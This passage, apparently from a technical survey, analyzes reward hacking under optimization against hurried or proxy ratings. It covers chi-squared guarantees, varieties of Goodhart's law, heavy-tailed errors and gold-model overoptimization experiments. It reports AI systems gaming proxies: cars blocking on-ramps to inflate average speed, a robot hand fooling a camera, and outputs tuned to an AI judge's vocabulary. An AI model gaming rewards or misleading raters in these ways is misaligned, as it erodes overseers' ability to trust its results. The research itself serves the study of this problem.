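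A higher correlation extends the guarantee to larger n, but slowly. If F is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 guarantees an improvement up to n = 5, a correlation of 0.95 up to about n = 140, and a correlation of 0.99 up to about n = 1,000. For any correlation below 1, the guarantee eventually fails as n increases, because √χ² grows roughly like √(n/2) while the gain in F grows only like √(2·log n).

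These limits allow for a worst case in which slow ratings fall steeply among the outputs that optimization favors. A researcher who could rule that out, or who knew that large rating errors were as rare as in a normal distribution, could derive a much stronger guarantee from the same correlation. The guarantee also assumes that optimization only changes how often the system produces outputs it could already produce. If the optimized system produces outputs that the base distribution never yields, χ² is infinite and the measured correlation does not apply to them.

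### Correlated proxies in reinforcement learning

Laidlaw and colleagues developed their guarantee for reinforcement learning in general, where the proxy may be a person's rating or a formula written by an engineer. They start with a base policy, a reasonable way of behaving before optimization, and call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. They say reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Under this definition, mediocre results don't count as hacking if they are no worse than the base policy's. The example above would count as hacking only after about n = 430, even though its slow ratings start falling at n = 50.

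One of their five test environments simulates highway traffic in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated in ordinary human driving. But self-driving cars optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop and stay on a ramp, so the data used to measure the correlation contained hardly any of this behavior.

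The other environments covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes patients, a small grid world and RLHF. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, the correlation broke down under optimization, and the true reward fell below its starting level. The RLHF environment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, so it contained no human judgments, fast or slow.

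The guarantee also suggests penalizing χ² divergence instead of KL divergence during training. In the RLHF environment, the base policy earned a median true reward of 16.4, and optimization without any penalty reduced this to 9.2. The best setting of the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.8, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.9, so most of the benefit came from using a well-tuned penalty of either kind. The choice between penalties mattered more in some other environments. In the grid world, where the base policy earned 5.9, the KL penalty reached at most 7.1 and the χ² penalty 9.2. Choosing the best strength for either penalty required knowing the true reward, which developers who rely on fast ratings usually don't know.

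### Four possible curves

The guarantee only states how bad slow ratings could be at a given level of optimization. Khalaf and colleagues ask what shape the whole curve can take. Their theorem applies to methods with a single setting that controls optimization pressure, such as n in best-of-n. Its conditions, put in terms of fast and slow ratings, are:

- Turning up the setting always shifts probability toward higher fast ratings. For any two settings, the ratio of an output's probability under the stronger one to its probability under the weaker one must increase with its fast rating.
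- The rate at which the logarithm of an output's probability changes with the setting must be continuous and must also increase with the fast rating.
- Slow ratings are bounded, as they are on any scale with a top and a bottom.

Khalaf and colleagues also assume that no two outputs tie, so they can replace each fast rating with its rank u. Best-of-n meets the conditions on probability. For n₁ < n₂, the probability density of u under n₂ divided by its density under n₁ is (n₂/n₁) · u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u. The log of the density changes with n at a rate of 1/n + log u, which also increases with u.

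The theorem's conclusion is that the average slow rating either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four curves, and Khalaf and colleagues match them to the relation between fast and slow ratings at the two ends of the scale:

| Average slow rating as optimization increases | Among the lowest-rated outputs, as F rises | Among the highest-rated outputs, as F rises |
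|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | S rises | S rises |
| Rise, then fall | S rises | S falls |
| Fall, then rise | S falls | S rises |
| Immediate decline | S falls | S falls |

Khalaf and colleagues call the rise-then-fall pattern reward hacking. Fall-then-rise would occur if, for example, fast raters preferred shallow answers to moderately careful ones but recognized outstanding ones. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady gain is also possible.

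The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose an output at rank u has a slow rating of u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative. Under best-of-n, the average slow rating changes direction twice, rising from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falling to 0.31 by about n = 54 and then climbing again to reach 0.46 at n = 1,000. The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with the setting.

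The claim holds for best-of-n if the average slow rating changes direction at most once as the fast rating rises. The average slow rating under best-of-n then also changes direction at most once as n increases. This condition covers many plausible cases, such as slow ratings that rise with the fast rating up to some point and then decline.

The worked example violates the extra condition. Average S rises with F among ordinary outputs, drops sharply at F = 5, and recovers above 5, where only ordinary outputs remain. Under best-of-n, the average slow rating therefore falls to a low of about −4.8 near n = 5,500. It is positive again by about n = 200,000, when the draws reliably include an excellent ordinary output that fast raters score above the misleading ones. This recovery requires fast ratings that can exceed 5. If 5 were the maximum, an excellent output could at best tie with the misleading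 ones.

The column for the highest-rated outputs is more informative than the one for the lowest-rated. As n grows, best-of-n selects more heavily from the top of the scale, so the trend there determines the curve's eventual direction. The trend among the lowest-rated outputs is a less reliable guide to how the curve begins, because best-of-n starts at n = 1 with the whole base distribution, and its first step depends on the covariance across all of it. If slow ratings rise with fast ones among the lowest-rated tenth of outputs and fall among the rest, the table predicts a rise and then a fall, but best-of-n can lower the average slow rating from the start.

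### What an agreement study would find

Studies of natural outputs contain little information about the top of the scale. Suppose a team rates 500 natural outputs from the worked example, once quickly and once slowly. The chance that none of the 500 is misleading is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. If none is, the team would measure a correlation of about 0.89 and see nothing unusual in the scatter plot. They would need about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one misleading output.

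If one of the 500 outputs were misleading, the correlation would drop to about 0.81, and the team might reasonably mistake that point for a data-entry error.

Reusing the sample more efficiently doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's post describes an efficient way to estimate best-of-n results from a single set of rated outputs. The method weights each output by the number of subsets of size n in which it has the highest fast rating, which gives an estimate for every n up to the size of the set. If a set of 500 outputs contained no misleading ones, the method would on average estimate the slow rating at n = 500 to be about 2.7, when the true figure is −0.3.

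The team would learn far more from slow ratings of selected outputs. Fifty outputs chosen by best-of-1,000 would contain about 31 misleading ones, and the correlation between fast and slow ratings among outputs selected this way is about −0.9. A milder test with best-of-50, where the average slow rating peaks, would also work. Fifty outputs selected that way would include at least one misleading output 92% of the time, so the team could discover the problem before optimization had done any net harm.

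Studying fifty selected outputs also takes only a tenth as many slow judgments as studying 500 natural ones. But to select fifty at n = 1,000, the team would have to generate 50,000 outputs and get a fast rating for each. For most teams that means using a reward model, which may not overrate the same outputs as people do. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the best setting, similarly needs both proxy and true scores for a set of outputs. They suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but more expensive reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. If the true score is a slow human judgment, collecting the scores takes hours of people's time.

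## Which rating errors cause a breakdown, and which do not

The correlation between fast and slow judgments measures how much fast raters err, but not which outputs they misjudge. Optimization makes some errors much more common and leaves others harmless, so to predict a breakdown, we need to know which errors fast raters make.

### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the collapse can happen. The paper focuses on regulators and metrics, but each of the four has an equivalent in the judgments of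 a hurried rater.

In the regressional variety of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. For example, a tired rater might give an 8 to an answer that deserves a 6. Selecting the highest-rated answer favors answers that were rated too high by chance, which produces the winner's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. Because nothing in the output caused the error, another rater would probably not repeat it, and a system can't learn to cause it.

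The extremal variety arises when optimization produces outputs unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Suppose raters prefer longer answers, and longer answers are in fact better between 50 and 300 words. A system optimized for their ratings may write 3,000 words, where that rule no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such oversimplified rules from a change in regime, such as wind exceeding the speed a gauge can measure. Hurried raters have a similar limit. In two minutes a person can check a three-line calculation but not a forty-line proof, so their rating of the proof depends mostly on how it looks.

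In the causal variety, optimization changes the proxy directly. Careful writers tend to check their facts and tidy their prose, so polish accompanies accuracy in outputs that haven't been optimized against raters. Training can increase polish without the care that produced both. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which the judge was a language model. A revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

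In the adversarial variety, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. An example would be a system that predicted its raters' mistakes and chose outputs because they would mislead the raters.

The boundaries between these varieties are blurry. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversarial agents cause harm through the other three varieties. A fluent but false answer can be extremal if best-of-n finds it among natural outputs, and causal if training has taught the system to write fluently regardless of the facts. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera was not adversarial in the full sense, because it had no goal of fooling anyone.

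The argument about fast raters depends only on extremal error. Causal effects can make a breakdown more likely during training, and an adversarial system could find misleading outputs faster, but ordinary selection is enough to cause a breakdown if such outputs are available. Regressional error alone usually makes fast ratings too optimistic without making the outputs worse.

Collecting more fast ratings reduces random errors but not mistakes that most raters share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting can make matters worse. Suppose 90% of raters approve of a good output and 60% approve of a misleading one. A majority of nine independent raters would approve of the good output 99.9% of the time and the misleading one 73% of the time, so voting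 multiplies approvals of the good output by 1.11 and of the misleading one by 1.22. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the share of good outputs that heavy selection can reach exactly when it multiplies false approvals by more than true ones. The language-model judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Random errors with light and heavy tails

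Even random errors can ruin selection if very large ones are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a fast rating F that equals the slow rating S plus an error X that is independent of S. It models optimization as keeping only outputs whose fast rating exceeds a threshold t. As t grows without limit, the average slow rating of the kept outputs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

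With light-tailed errors, the average slow rating rises without limit. The theorem assumes that:

- S has a finite mean and no upper bound.
- The ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t increases.

Normally distributed errors satisfy the second assumption. An error above five standard deviations is less than 1% as common as one above four.

With heavy-tailed errors, the average slow rating returns to its natural mean, as if nobody had selected at all. Here the assumptions are:

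- S has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. For a very high threshold, the sum of two independent errors exceeds it about twice as often as one error does, which means that a very large sum usually comes from one very large error.
- Large values of S are sufficiently rarer than large errors. Formally, t^p · P(S > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p > 1.

Suppose the slow rating S and the error X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an output has a fast rating of 8. Most likely S and X are both about 4, because two values of 4 are much more probable than an 8 and a 0. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, extreme fast ratings mostly come from one very large error on an output of ordinary quality. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little strong for this result, because the average slow rating doesn't fall below where it started when S and X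 are independent.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the whole curve for several distributions, also assuming independence. In two of its cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution in one and a power law in the other. The next table gives the average slow rating in an example of each, with normal errors for comparison. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.149 in all three columns, so the correlation between fast and slow ratings on natural outputs is 0.89 in each. In the power-law column, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^(−2.5) once x exceeds 0.1.

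| Outputs kept | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

With exponential errors, the average slow rating stops changing once the threshold is above 1, because raising it further removes the same fraction of good and bad outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, since further optimization is useless but harmless. With power-law errors, the average slow rating rises and then loses nearly all of its gain, which they call a strong effect. At the top 10%, the power-law column has the highest average of the three, so the results of mild selection do not reveal the later loss.

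El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a stopping rule for errors of this kind. If the correlation between fast and slow ratings is ρ, keeping a smaller share of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is the top 14% for ρ = 0.99 and about the top half for ρ = 0.9. The rule is very cautious in the power-law example, where the average slow rating keeps rising until only about the top 10% of outputs are kept.

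### When the error depends on quality

Independence is the least plausible assumption in these theorems. It would mean that raters are just as likely to overrate a bad answer as an excellent one, and by the same amounts.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the model's errors are light-tailed. Such errors should not cause overoptimization if they are independent of quality, yet researchers have observed overoptimization with reward models. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the errors probably depend on quality, though they allow that a better search might uncover heavy tails.

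Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how fragile the good result is. Slow ratings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fast raters make normally distributed errors on middling outputs, those with slow ratings between −1 and 1, and judge all other outputs perfectly. Very high fast ratings then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, because truly excellent outputs are rarer. As the fast rating increases, the average slow rating approaches 1, the top of the middling range (not 0, as Kwa and colleagues state), so further selection stops helping. If raters had made the same normally distributed errors on every output, the average slow rating would have kept rising without limit, even though they would have judged the best outputs less accurately.

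Selection can also make outputs worse when rating errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails are heaviest for the worst outputs. Strong selection then favors worse and worse outputs, and the average slow rating falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when quality is low. In its example, average quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. When error and quality are related, the weight of the tail is therefore not enough to predict a breakdown.

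When fast and slow ratings are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting for higher fast ratings keeps raising quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation between the two ratings among the selected outputs still shrinks toward zero, which they call "benign". Outputs above a very high threshold have nearly equal fast ratings, so the small differences between those ratings carry little information. A lack of correlation among heavily selected outputs therefore does not show that optimization has done damage. To test for damage, a researcher would have to compare the average slow rating of these outputs with that of less selected ones.

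### Ratings with a maximum

Most rating scales are bounded, so no error can exceed the scale's range. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, although it may behave that way over the range that matters. On a ten-point scale, unlike in the theorems, a large n will almost always produce several outputs rated 10, and best-of-n has to pick among them at random. The result then depends on what share of the outputs rated 10 are bad.

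Iyengar gives exact formulas for outputs that are either right or wrong. Start with raters who only approve or reject. A share p of natural outputs is right, and raters approve of right outputs with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If the system draws N outputs and submits a random approved one, the chance that it submits a right one is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

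This never falls as N grows, and it levels off at a/s, the share of approved outputs that are right. For raters who approve 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 90% on an easy task where half of the natural outputs are right, but only 32% on a hard task where 5% are.

Iyengar also shows why early gains can look as though the raters never made a mistake. Wrong approvals lower the success rate by at most N times the false-approval rate, relative to what it would be if raters never approved a wrong output. If raters approve one wrong output in 1,000, the loss at N = 10 is at most one percentage point.

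Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, prove that if an automatic checker sometimes passes wrong answers, resampling until one passes has an upper limit on accuracy, however much computation is available. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm of submitting a wrong answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual grading and found that accuracy generally rose with more samples under both, though the gap between the two persisted.

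For the average quality to fall, outputs with the top rating have to be worse than those rated slightly lower. An approve-or-reject scale can't show this pattern under pure selection, but a finer scale can:

| Fast rating | Share of natural outputs | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or lower | 80% | 10% |
| 9 | 19% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 40% |

Iyengar's formula gives the chance that the highest-rated of N draws is good. For each rating, it multiplies the chance that this rating is the highest by the share of good outputs at that rating, then adds the results. With one draw, the chance is about 26%. It rises to 80% at N = 20, drops to 58% at N = 100 and settles at 40%, which is the share of good outputs among those rated 10. Heavy selection therefore loses about three quarters of the gain reached at N = 20 in this example, but still beats no selection. It would do worse than no selection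 only if fewer than 26% of the outputs rated 10 were good.

### Selecting outputs and generating new ones

Selecting outputs by fast rating can make outputs rated 9 more common, but it doesn't change what those outputs are like. Selection multiplies the probability of every output with the same fast rating by the same factor, so the average slow rating at each fast rating stays the same as before selection. The ideal solution of RLHF also has this property, because its factor e^(r/β) depends only on the reward r.

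Selection also reaches rare outputs slowly. If a type of misleading output occurs once in a million draws, best-of-n needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of including one. Training can reach it with much less sampling if small steps toward it earn slightly higher ratings.

Training can make a language model routinely produce a text that once had a probability of one in a trillion, which is too low for sampling to produce it in practice. Training rarely makes a text possible for the first time, because, as Wahi points out, such models normally give every possible text some probability above zero. A KL divergence of 10, about the level OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, is enough to take a type of output that made up one in 22,000 outputs before training and make it the only type the system produces.

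Real training also departs from the ideal solution and may change the average quality of outputs with a given fast rating. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so rewarding confidence on questions it can answer may make it sound confident on questions it can't. If polish is easier to learn than accuracy, outputs rated 9 after training could be worse on average than outputs rated 9 before it. Studies of natural outputs couldn't detect this change because it happens afterward.

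Iyengar offers some evidence that changing the generator can change the error rate of a fixed check. On three coding benchmarks, wrong programs from more capable models passed the tests more often than those from weaker models. However, nobody had trained the models against those tests. For checkers that give scores, Iyengar attributes the effect to the choice of passing threshold.

A deployed system can change its raters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users say whether they want more or less of something, and whose preferences drift toward what they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 candidate algorithms underestimated this drift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal, but the algorithm that scored highest on it achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi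 and Hoang do not treat it as strong evidence about real platforms.

### Low average error and high loss

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on a test set, which has the same problem as judging raters by their correlation. Suppose one output in 22,000 looks perfect to fast raters but is worthless, and all other ratings are exact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error is only 0.00005. But if fast raters score the worthless output above everything else, a system optimized hard enough would produce it every time.

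Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees that optimizing the learned reward gives nearly the best possible result. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions in which a reward model achieves that level and optimizing it still leads to a large loss. Similar problems remain when developers penalize the system for moving away from its starting behavior.

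The example shows why both halves of the result hold. If an output has probability q and raters misjudge it by d, it adds q · d² to the average squared error. So if the average squared error is below q · d², raters cannot have misjudged any output with probability q or higher by d or more. Developers might get the error that low in a small game with a few hundred situations. But a language model can write so many different texts, each so improbable, that no average error large enough to measure would rule out large mistakes on all of them.

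Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on the possible loss. Let ε² be the average squared error on natural outputs, and compare any method of choosing outputs with an ideal alternative that favors truly good ones. Let C be the average factor by which that alternative raises the probability of the outputs it produces. Huang and colleagues prove that for C of at least 16, there are always cases in which the chosen method falls short of the alternative by at least

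¼ · √(C · ε²).

If ε² = 0.001, the typical error is about 3 points on a 100-point scale. With that error, if the ideal alternative produces only the best one in 1,000 natural outputs, C is 1,000 and the shortfall can be 25 points. The shortfall is missed improvement, so the system may still be better than it was before optimization. The formula describes unfavorable cases that could exist, and only evidence about actual raters can show whether they do.

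### Errors that do no harm

Mathematically, optimizing a proxy can turn out better than the proxy predicts as well as worse. Suppose a slow rating S falls as the fast rating F rises to extreme values, and define a different slow rating S′ = 2F − S. On every output, S′ differs from F by as much as S does, but in the opposite direction. S′ therefore rises faster than F where S falls, and optimizing F would improve S′ more than the fast ratings suggest. Fast raters who recognize good work but underestimate how good the best of it is would produce errors like these.

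This "reverse Goodhart" case is a fair objection to inferring a breakdown merely from the fact that fast ratings are imperfect. The inference also needs a claim about how people judge. Close study can reveal hidden merit as well as hidden mistakes, but outputs with very high fast ratings already look excellent, so close study can lower their ratings more than it can raise them. That is a plausible reason to expect overrating near the top of the scale, but it doesn't establish how common overrating is or whether the best work also looks best.

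Some proxies also remain good guides under intense optimization. A system trained to maximize its score in the Atari game Breakout becomes extremely good at the game. The score is an imperfect measure of skill, since bricks farther back earn more points, but the player can only move a paddle, and no trick within the game earns a high score without good play. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues cite a racing game in which a system achieved a high score without completing the course. Both scores presumably track skill among ordinary players, but only the racing game offered a way to score highly without playing well. Fixing the spelling of a short sentence is closer to Breakout, because a fast rater can see everything that matters.

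An error that shifts all ratings equally does no harm. If every fast rating is two points too high, best-of-n makes the same choices, and in the RLHF solution the extra factor e^(2/β) cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Wahi uses this example to show that an inaccurate score can still rank outputs perfectly. But if lenient and strict raters judge different outputs, the differences in leniency no longer cancel and act as random noise.

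Wahi also gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the effect of a rating error depends on which outputs are overrated. One scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs that together make up 4% of the total. Its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality on natural outputs, and as n increases, best-of-n raises average quality from 0.31 to 0.68 before lowering it toward 0.10. The other scorer overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the total, so quality declines from the start. Its correlation with true quality is about −0.43, and even a small agreement study would probably reveal the problem. Testing is therefore most likely to miss errors on rare outputs with very high fast ratings.

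### Three conditions for a breakdown

For optimization against fast raters to start lowering slow ratings, three conditions have to hold:

1. Misleading outputs exist. Fast raters have to score some outputs highly that they would reject after careful study, and most of them have to make the same mistake. Random slips and uniform leniency don't count.

2. The optimizer can reach those outputs. For best-of-n, n has to be large enough to draw them, roughly one divided by their natural frequency. Training needs enough freedom to move away from the base distribution, and a path on which ratings keep improving. Great distance is not necessary if misleading outputs are already common.

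3. Misleading outputs crowd out good ones at high fast scores. As optimization pressure increases, the outputs that replace lower-rated ones have to be worse on average. Misleading outputs can be plentiful without causing a decline if excellent work reliably scores higher. For slow ratings to fall below their starting level, the outputs that optimization favors have to be worse than an average natural output.

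The third condition depends on the raters as well as the system, so developers can sometimes remove it without changing the optimizer. OpenAI did this by drawing white lines in the robot's scene.

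## Experiments with simulated raters

To find out whether real outputs meet these conditions, researchers need slow judgments of outputs at many levels of optimization, averaged over hundreds of prompts. Collecting that many from people is expensive, so most experiments replace the careful judge with a large reward model. Its scores count as the truth by definition, and researchers call it the "gold" model. A typical experiment has four steps:

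1. A language model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers train a cheaper reward model, the proxy, to predict those choices.
3. They optimize answers against the proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scores the answers at each level of optimization.

Scoring takes only computing time, so researchers can measure the entire curve, including any part where the gold score falls. The gold score stands in for the slow judgment and the proxy's score for the fast one. This comparison is loose, because most of these studies were designed to measure how far a reward model's scores can depart from the labels it was trained on, and none of them put raters under time pressure.

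### The original gold-model study

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers that versions of GPT-3 wrote in response to a broad range of instructions.

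As optimization against the proxy increased, the average gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

gain under best-of-n = d · (α − β · d)

gain under reinforcement learning = d · (α − β · log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. In the jointly normal case, the gain is proportional to √KL, so αd describes that steady improvement and β measures the departure from it. Gao and colleagues attribute the departure mainly to extremal error, since optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They chose the formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit, and the reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, predicted the results up to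 n = 60,000.

According to the formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If best-of-n peaked at n = 54, where the KL divergence is about 3, its gains would last until n was about 440,000. In the earlier example with 0.1% misleading outputs, slow ratings also peaked near n = 50, but the gains were gone by n = 430. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore much more gradual than one caused by a small group of disastrous outputs.

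These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Results for a single prompt can be erratic, as they were for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers drawn (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
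| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the answer "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. Its scores are treated as the truth only within the experiment.

### What made the proxy hold up better

Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher peaks. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

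Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. A low average error can in theory hide a disastrous mistake about a rare output, but average error seems to have been a useful guide in this experiment.

The larger of the two models that wrote answers did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and both models are weak by current standards. They warn that a system able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow their formulas.

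"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, in its reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, although the paper includes the caveat that this result may depend on the training settings.

Fresh labels should help more. Suppose developers divide the optimization into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new proxy on new labels before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

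k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d) + β · d · log k.

The extra gain is β · d · log k, so going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

### Later tests of the curve

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which answers earn reward for meeting written criteria. In a run on medical questions, performance on a separate, harder health benchmark peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

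Results from robotics are more mixed. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose up to 75 short movement sequences for a simulated robot arm, and a checker chose among them by predicting their results. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker, such as making its predicted object positions typically off by 10 cm.

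Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an error-free checker. The flawed checkers therefore lost almost half of the possible gain. Performance on some tasks got worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda, for example, its successes fell from five in ten attempts with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the problem most clearly, and ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate on a single task precisely.

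They also tested a rule that chose only from movements the checker predicted to be safe. When there were position errors, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The larger search found more movements the checker wrongly predicted to be safe, and filtering on those same predictions could not remove them.

### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

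√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the furthest that optimization may move from the base distribution.

Aouad and colleagues derive this from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A limited budget caps the gain at σ√(2K), as in the normal case. Limited data also caps the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If a share p of answers suits a given prompt, the optimizer can at best choose the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which on average is at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The lower of the two caps limits the gain. They also construct datasets that come within a constant factor of the limit and prove that noisy labels give a rule of the same form.

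This also suggests stopping optimization once K exceeds about log(pM), because the labels can't support any further gain. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so the number of draws n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to Arena. For each of ten dataset sizes, starting at 600 comparisons, they trained a proxy and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

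With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Statistical tests favored √log M over log M for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless, but did not distinguish between them for the smallest. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the gain still grew about as slowly.

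With growth this slow, extra labels add little for their cost. √log M rises from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000. Doubling the dataset to 600,000 would add less than a tenth of that improvement. Developers would need about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the whole improvement, or 150 million if log M is the correct curve. Labeling 1.2 billion pairs would cost almost $9 million at the price estimated earlier for quick comparisons of video clips ($36 per 5,000), and comparing written answers usually takes longer.

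Developers might do worse in practice than the rule implies, because Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold scores, which developers without slow judgments can't do. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more labels from that of having more varied ones. The gold scores were not exactly normal, but the rule still fitted well.

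The gold model supplied every label, so the rule describes what developers gain by collecting more slow judgments. Collecting more fast judgments would instead make the proxy better at predicting fast judgments, including the mistakes that most fast raters share.

### Hedging and caution

Researchers have used the same design to test ways of limiting the damage. Khalaf and colleagues tested a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their HedgeTune procedure searches for the λ at which the true score has zero covariance with the proxy's ranking among the selected answers. The covariance identity gives the same condition for the peak.

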